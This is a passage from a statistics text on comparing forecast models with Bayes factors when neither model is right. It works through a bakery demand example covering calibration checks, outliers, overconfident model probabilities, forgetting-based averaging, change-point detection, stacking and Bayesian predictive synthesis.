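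## What do the factors show when neither model is right, or when the better model changes?

Suppose the standard deviation of daily demand at the bakery is 15 loaves. In units of ten loaves, M1's forecast, N(0, 1), is then too narrow, and M2's, N(0, 4), is too wide. As the record grows, the Bayes factors will still come to strongly favor the model whose forecast is closer to the true distribution.

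### The average log factor

Let g be the density that really produces the observations. The Kullback–Leibler distance from g to a forecast p is

D(g, p) = ∫ g(y) log[g(y)/p(y)] dy.

This is the average amount by which someone who knew g would beat the forecast on the log score. It is zero if the forecast is exactly right and positive otherwise. (Unlike an ordinary distance, it changes if g and p swap places.) Adding and subtracting log g gives the average log factor:

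E(log H_t) = E[log g − log p_2] − E[log g − log p_1] = D(g, p_2) − D(g, p_1).

If the observations are independent and all come from g, the mean log factor approaches this difference as the record grows. When demand is normal with variance v and centred on the forecasts, the difference is 0.693 − 0.375v.

| True standard deviation, in loaves | Distance to M1 | Distance to M2 | Mean log factor |
|---|---|---|---|
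| 5 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 10 (M1 is right) | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 13.6 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.22 | 0.07 | −0.15 |
| 20 (M2 is right) | 0.81 | 0 | −0.81 |
| 100 | 47.2 | 10.4 | −36.8 |

The Bayes factor only ranks the two models, so a large factor does not mean that the better one is good. The factor favours M1 by almost twice as much when the true figure is 5 loaves as when M1 is exactly right. At 100 loaves it favours M2 by an enormous margin, although only 26 per cent of outcomes would fall inside M2's 90 per cent intervals.

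Nearly the same rule applies to models that estimate their coefficients. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) derives the average log Bayes factor for two linear regressions with the same known noise variance. This average depends on the difference between the distances, plus an adjustment for the number of coefficients in each model.

### Checking whether the better model is any good

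An analyst can judge a model by itself by checking whether outcomes are consistent with its forecasts. The usual tool is the probability integral transform, which Dawid proposed for this purpose in 1984. For each observation, the analyst records u_t, the probability the model gave beforehand to a value no higher than the one that occurred. If the forecasts are right, these numbers are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A histogram with a hump in the middle means the forecasts are too wide, a U shape means they are too narrow, and a slope means they are biased.

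Wu and Griffin (2026), in *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions*, explain how this check relates to the log score. At any step, D(g, p) equals the Kullback–Leibler distance between the distribution of u_t and a uniform distribution. Calibration therefore depends on each model's own distance from the truth, while the Bayes factor gives only the difference between the two models' distances. In the tied case in the table, the running total has no trend, but the histograms would show that both models are miscalibrated, because 77 per cent of outcomes would fall inside M1's 90 per cent intervals and 98 per cent inside M2's.

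Forecasts can be flawed even when their histogram is flat. In one of Wu and Griffin's simulations, the forecasts were too narrow in some periods and too wide in others, and these errors largely cancelled out in a histogram of the whole record. Separate histograms for shorter periods would help. A forecaster who repeats the long-run distribution of demand every day can also produce a flat histogram, despite ignoring differences between days such as Saturday and Monday. Forecasters therefore usually aim for the narrowest forecasts that remain calibrated, and the Bayes factor helps them choose among models that pass the calibration check.

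An analyst who finds a fault can correct the forecasts by reshaping them so that past values of u_t would have been evenly spread. This doesn't always improve them. Wu and Griffin combined four models of US inflation, and the combination clearly failed the tests for an even spread because it tended to predict too much inflation. The best correction raised the log score by 0.03 per quarter, while a more flexible one, with 13 parameters to estimate from at most 150 values, lowered it by 0.045. Both changes could be due to chance.

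### One extreme observation

In the recurring example, an error of 6 gives a log factor of 0.693 − 0.375 × 36 = −12.8. When M1 is right, the log factor averages 0.32 per step, so this one error cancels about 40 steps of average gain.

There is a good case for such a heavy penalty. The chance of an error that large was about 1 in 500 million under M1 and 1 in 370 under M2. A baker who believed M1 would have seen no reason to prepare for such a day, and the same overconfidence could be disastrous in a hospital or a bank.

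But suppose that demand was really 206 loaves and someone typed 260. The correct entry would have added 0.56 to M1's total, but the wrong one subtracts 12.8. A single typing error then determines which model comes out ahead, even if the record covers months. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) attributes the problem to the fact that the log score has no lower limit. Removing one outlier or slightly changing a model's tails can therefore lead to very different conclusions.

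Both arguments are sound, and which one applies depends on whether the observation is genuine. As a simple precaution, the analyst can recalculate the total without its most extreme step. If the conclusion changes, the analyst should investigate the observation behind that step before trusting either result.

There are also ways to limit the damage in advance:

- **Heavier tails.** If both forecasts are Student t curves with 3 degrees of freedom and the same scales as before, an error of 6 costs M1 only 1.7 log units.
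- **A different score.** The continuous ranked probability score adds up the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative probability and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. On this score an error of 6 cancels about six ordinary steps of M1's gain, and even an infinite error would cancel hardly more. But differences in this score can't multiply anyone's odds, and it is a poor guide for people who care mainly about extremes.
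- **A score for one region.** A baker who worries only about running out could use the censored likelihood score. It uses the density when demand is above some limit and otherwise only the total probability of staying below it. Simply giving more weight to the log score on busy days would make it improper.

Jewson also reviews methods that raise the likelihood to a power below 1. When the forecasts are already fixed, this has the same effect as the power in Frazier and Poskitt's statistic. It weakens the evidence for whichever model is ahead, but the outlier still cancels the evidence from 40 ordinary steps.

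### Why model probabilities run to 0 or 1

With even starting odds, the log odds on M1 are the running total of the log factors. When the true standard deviation is 15 loaves, this total should be about −15 after 100 days, which gives M2 a probability of 99.99997 per cent even though M2 is wrong. The calculation assumes that one of the two models is right, so it divides all the probability between them. A small average advantage also adds up each day, so the total grows in proportion to the length of the record.

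The probabilities become extreme even when the models are equally wrong. With a true standard deviation of 13.6 loaves, the total has no trend, but after T days it is typically about √T from zero. M1's probability is between 1 and 99 per cent in roughly 36 per cent of records after 100 days, 12 per cent after 1,000 and 4 per cent after 10,000. In the other records, the analyst would be almost certain of one model by chance.

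Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, show the same effect with a fair coin and two wrong models, which give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.6. After 1,000 tosses, one model or the other has a probability above 99 per cent in 73 per cent of records. Yang and Zhu then change the first model's probability of heads to 0.42, which makes it the less wrong of the two. The evidence eventually favours it, but after 1,000 tosses the worse model still has a probability above 99 per cent in about 15 per cent of records. They suspect that this explains why biologists so often find near-certain support for evolutionary trees that contradict one another.

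Oelrich and colleagues found similar overconfidence in a well-known comparison of nine models of the US economy, in which one model had a probability of 99 per cent. They built 1,000 alternative datasets by joining randomly chosen blocks of the original data. In 35 per cent of these, one model had a probability above 99 per cent, but which model it was varied among five of the nine. Their analysis of regressions suggests that overconfidence is most likely when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, have many coefficients that they don't share, or understate the noise. Repeating the comparison on resampled data is a good way to check whether a large Bayes factor would persist if the data were slightly different.

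The collapse does little harm if the goal is only to keep up with the best single model. Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025) explain in *Bayesian Ensembling* that an average that starts with equal weights on K models stays within a factor of K of the best one, which is the limit given earlier for settings chosen in hindsight. The collapse does harm when a mixture would forecast better than any single model, or when the best model changes.

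### When one-step accuracy is not the goal

Lavine, Lindon and West raise a different objection in *Adaptive Variable Selection for Sequential Prediction in Multivariate Dynamic Models*. Because a marginal likelihood is a product of one-step densities, it measures only one-step accuracy, which is rarely all a forecaster wants. A model with a high marginal likelihood may be useless for forecasting two years ahead or lead to poor decisions.

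One proposal is to weight each model by its starting probability times exp(τ × score), where the score measures past success at the actual task and τ sets how strongly the data affect the weight. If the score is the total one-step log density and τ is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating.

In a simulation, the outcome depended on two variables, one with a steady effect and one whose effect changed quickly. Standard updating nearly always kept the variable with the changing effect, which helps to forecast the next observation. Task-based weights, which were based on forecasts 25 steps ahead, always favoured a model without it. In monthly forecasts of US inflation, consumer spending and bond yields from 1996 to 2016, task-based weights gave better density forecasts 24 months ahead, and standard updating did better at short range.

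### Letting old evidence fade

A window of recent factors can reveal that the better model has changed, but it doesn't say how to weight the models for the next forecast. Dynamic model averaging does this by adding a forgetting step to Bayes' rule. In the form that Liu (2021), in *Robust Sequential Online Prediction with Dynamic Ensemble of Multiple Models*, gives, the analyst first raises yesterday's weights to a power α slightly below 1 and rescales them:

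w_k* = w_{k,t−1}^α / Σ_j w_{j,t−1}^α.

When the observation arrives, Bayes' rule updates the result as usual:

w_{k,t} = w_k* p_k(y_t) / Σ_j w_j* p_j(y_t).

The forgetting step does to the model weights what West's power discounting does to the prior for a hidden level. With two models, the two steps reduce to

log odds today = α × log odds yesterday + log H_t,

so a factor from n steps ago counts α^n times as much as today's.

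Suppose M1 has a probability of 90 per cent, which is odds of 9 to 1, and α is 0.95. Forgetting lowers the odds to 8.1. An error of 2 then gives a factor of 0.45 and brings them down to 3.6, a probability of 78 per cent. Without forgetting it would have been 80 per cent. The difference is small on any one day but builds up, as the earlier example shows, in which M1 is right for 60 days and M2 is right after that. These are the expected log odds on M1:

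| Day | No forgetting (α = 1) | α = 0.99 | α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 19.1 | 14.4 | 6.1 |
| 70 | 11.0 | 5.3 | −2.8 |
| 80 | 3.0 | −2.9 | −8.2 |

With α = 0.95, the expected log odds turn against M1 in 7 days instead of 24. If M1 had been right for 600 days beforehand, this would still take 7 days, whereas ordinary updating would take 237.

A drawback is that the analyst can never become very sure of a small difference. Suppose the wider of the bakery forecasts with variances of 70 and 90 and the same centre is right. With α = 0.95, the expected log odds settle at a level that gives it a weight of only 59 per cent, however long the record. According to Lavine, Lindon and West, earlier studies found values of α between 0.95 and 1 suitable.

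### Estimating when the change happened

Online change-point detection assumes that the process sometimes changes abruptly, and it keeps a probability for every possible date of the last change. *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues, 2024) treats it as one of a large family of methods that differ mainly in how they represent change.

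Each possible date has its own forecast, fitted only to the data since then. Before each observation, the analyst assumes a small chance h of a new change. When the observation arrives,

- the weight of each existing date becomes its old weight × (1 − h) × the density that its forecast gave to the observation;
- a change today receives the weight h × the density of the observation under a fresh prior;
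- the analyst rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose demand has long followed N(0, 1) and h is 1 per cent. After a change, the new level comes from N(0, 9), so the forecast for the first observation after the change is N(0, 10). If the next observation is 4, the probability of a change that day rises to 81 per cent. If the one after it is also 4, the probability that the change happened on the first day rises to 99.7 per cent. If it is 0 instead, that probability falls to 9 per cent, and the first value looks like an outlier.

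Change-point detection averages over all possible starting dates, whereas the local Bayes factor keeps only the one with the strongest evidence against M1. This averaging gives a complete forecast density for the next observation, so the analyst can use a Bayes factor to compare the method with M1, as with any other model. The method requires a value for h and a prior for what follows a change. A vague prior makes changes harder to detect, just as a very wide alternative does in a monitor.

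### Combining forecasts instead of choosing

In the tied case, with a true standard deviation of 13.6 loaves, an equal mixture of the two forecasts beats each of them by 0.093 log units a day, or a factor of about 10,000 over 100 days. Weighting the forecasts by ordinary model probabilities would not capture this gain, because those probabilities would usually settle on one of them.

Stacking chooses the weights that maximise the total log score of the mixture. Waxman and colleagues update these weights after every observation and point out that this is the same problem as managing a share portfolio, where each model is a share and its density for the outcome is the day's return. Stacking corresponds to restoring fixed proportions every day, while ordinary model averaging corresponds to buying shares once and holding them, so the best performer ends up dominating.

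The comparison used five real datasets, including two from robot arms whose conditions changed over time. On each dataset, each method combined five versions of one regression model, which differed in how fast their coefficients could drift. The table gives the median log score per observation, where higher is better.

| Dataset | Ordinary averaging | Dynamic model averaging | Stacking with forgetting |
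|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators | −0.59 | −0.59 | −0.58 |
| SARCOS (robot arm) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Kuka (robot arm) | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| CaData | −0.84 | −0.81 | −0.80 |
| CPU Small | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Forgetting helped most on the Kuka data, where stacking with forgetting assigned the outcomes about 13 per cent more density than ordinary averaging. Stacking with forgetting led dynamic model averaging by at most 0.04. Waxman and colleagues also found that faster forgetting can improve dynamic model averaging when conditions change a lot, so part of that lead may come from the forgetting rate they used.

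Every mixture has a limitation that better weights can't remove. If one model forecasts 210 loaves, another forecasts 220 and demand averages 200, the mean of any mixture will be too high. Bayesian predictive synthesis avoids this by treating the forecasts as evidence about the outcome. McAlinn and West (2017), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, write the combined forecast from J models as

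p(y) = ∫ a(y | x_1, …, x_J) h_1(x_1) … h_J(x_J) dx_1 … dx_J,

where h_j is model j's forecast density and a describes what the analyst would expect if the models' values were x_1 to x_J. In their main version, a is a regression:

y_t = θ_0t + θ_1t x_1t + … + θ_Jt x_Jt + noise.

The coefficients drift as they do in a dynamic linear model. They needn't be positive or add up to 1, and the intercept θ_0t can correct a bias that all the models share. Suppose the two bakery forecasts are N(210, 100) and N(220, 400), the intercept is −15, each coefficient is ½ and the noise variance is 20. The combined forecast then has mean −15 + 105 + 110 = 200 and variance 20 + 100/4 + 400/4 = 145. Uncertainty about the coefficients would increase this variance.

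McAlinn and West used synthesis to combine four simple models of quarterly US inflation. Before the test period began, ordinary averaging had put almost all its weight on one model, which used only past inflation. From 1990 to 2014, synthesis relied most on a different model, which also used interest rates and unemployment. Synthesis had a mean squared error at least 10 per cent lower than that of every model and every other combination they tried.

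Wu and Griffin repeated the inflation exercise, this time comparing synthesis with a stronger alternative, a mixture whose weights depend mainly on recent log scores. Synthesis averaged a log score of 0.064 per quarter, against −0.030 for the mixture. Over 100 quarters, this difference gives a cumulative Bayes factor of about 12,000 in favour of synthesis.

However, the inflation results may overstate how well synthesis performs. McAlinn and West say they chose their discount factors because they gave accurate forecasts, and Wu and Griffin took their settings from McAlinn and West's code. Wu and Griffin's second application, to monthly returns on nine currencies, is a more independent test. Synthesis had a lower log score than the mixture for seven of the nine currencies, although its point forecasts were about as good. Its 90 per cent intervals were wider for every currency and contained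 up to 96 per cent of outcomes. Narrowing them with a correction that adapted over time raised the log score for the euro, the Swiss franc and the yen by up to 0.05 per month.
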